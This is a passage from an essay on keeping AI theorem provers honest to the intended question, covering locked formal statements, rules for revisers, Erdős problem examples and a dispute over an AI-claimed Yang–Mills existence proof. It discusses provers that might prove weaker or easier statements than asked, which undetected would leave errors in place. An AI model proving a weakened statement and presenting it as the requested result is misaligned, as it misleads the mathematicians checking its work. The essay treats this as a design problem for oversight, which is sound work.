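On this easy problem, a strict lock reduces the number of unfaithful certificates, but the user also loses many good ones. Replacing only the disproved statements recovers the loss and does slightly better than free retries. A disproof removes only false statements, whereas a failed search also removes faithful statements that are hard to prove. The calculation assumes that the original claim is true and that the prover finds every disproof. On the hard problem, where only 7 percent of the statements are false, replacing them makes little difference.

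Locking the statement doesn't have to prevent a prover from using an easier but equivalent version of a theorem, as Mathesis did when it replaced an integral with algebra. The prover can prove the easier version first and then derive the locked statement from it. The derivation takes extra work, but it proves that the two versions agree, so nobody has to judge by reading them whether the change was fair.

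The expert time required is harder to estimate. Experts had to read one line of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem and three short passages for Bradač's main theorem. A theory that needs dozens of new definitions would require far more reading, and someone has to do it before knowing whether a proof will be found.

### Revising a statement without seeing the proof attempt

Trellis allows changes to an approved statement but returns each one to a person. This settles who decides, but the person's information matters too. Someone who knows exactly where a proof failed also knows which condition to drop. Stricter rules could keep that knowledge away from the person who revises the statement:

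- The reviser sees the question, the formal statement and its definitions, but no partial proofs or comments from the prover.
- The reviser also receives any checked disproof, and any checked proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.
- Every change has to rest on the question or its source, and "the prover failed" doesn't count as a reason.
- The project keeps every version of the statement and publishes the number of attempts on each.
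- Successful proofs trigger the same review of the statement as disproofs do.

Erdős problem 123 shows why it is safer to give a statement's reviser disproofs than failed attempts. The problem as literally worded can be disproved by setting all three numbers to 1, and a reviser who received that disproof would have reason only to exclude 1. But if the reviser saw from the prover's notes that only the case of 3, 5 and 7 had been proved, they might restrict the theorem to those numbers, replacing the open question with a known result.

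A disproof can also be the right answer. If the reviser rewrote every disproved statement until the prover could no longer refute it, a false conjecture would turn into a different, true one. The reviser therefore has to decide whether the counterexample relies on a technicality plainly outside the question's intended meaning or shows that the answer is no.

The rule about successful proofs helps catch errors that make a theorem easier to prove. Such errors end in an accepted proof, which gives nobody a reason to look further, whereas disproofs tend to expose errors that make a theorem false. A project that reviewed only its disproofs would gradually repair the false statements and leave the weak ones in place.

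Even a reviser who knows only that a proof search failed may assume that the statement is too strong. A project could avoid this by giving the reviser a mix of failed, proved and untried statements to review, without saying which are which.

Some of the record-keeping already exists. *From Solvers to Research* notes that *Formal Conjectures* provides versioned statements and frozen subsets for testing, so outsiders can see which wording a prover was asked to prove.

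### Questions that no library has stated

The strongest design can be used only for questions that somebody has already formalized, which excludes most new questions and some old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 65 Erdős problems for their benchmark, and an AI pipeline had to write statements for the 17 that had none in *Formal Conjectures*.

An existing statement may also have the wrong form. One problem in the library was to find the fewest colors that can color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, but the benchmark had to consist of claims that a model could prove or disprove, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

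A dispute over the Yang–Mills problem shows what can happen when the formal statement arrives together with the proof. Solving the problem requires rigorously constructing a type of theory that physicists use to describe fundamental forces, and proving that the theory has a property called a mass gap. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked whether the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. On November 10 the committee declared itself satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

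The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's model proved a kind of existence that the official description of the problem rules out. The description "specifically exclude[s] weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. Mint, however, quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the description, as calling the proof a "very important milestone".

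The two sides disagree about whether the theorem is the one the problem asks for, and neither side's argument depends on an error in the proof. There is no evidence that the model chose a weaker form of existence because it was easier to prove, and a human team might well have started with the same result. But the official description existed only in words, and the physicists had to judge a formal version after OpenAI had announced success. If experts had written and published a Lean statement of the existence problem before the search began, they would have had to decide then whether weak existence was enough.
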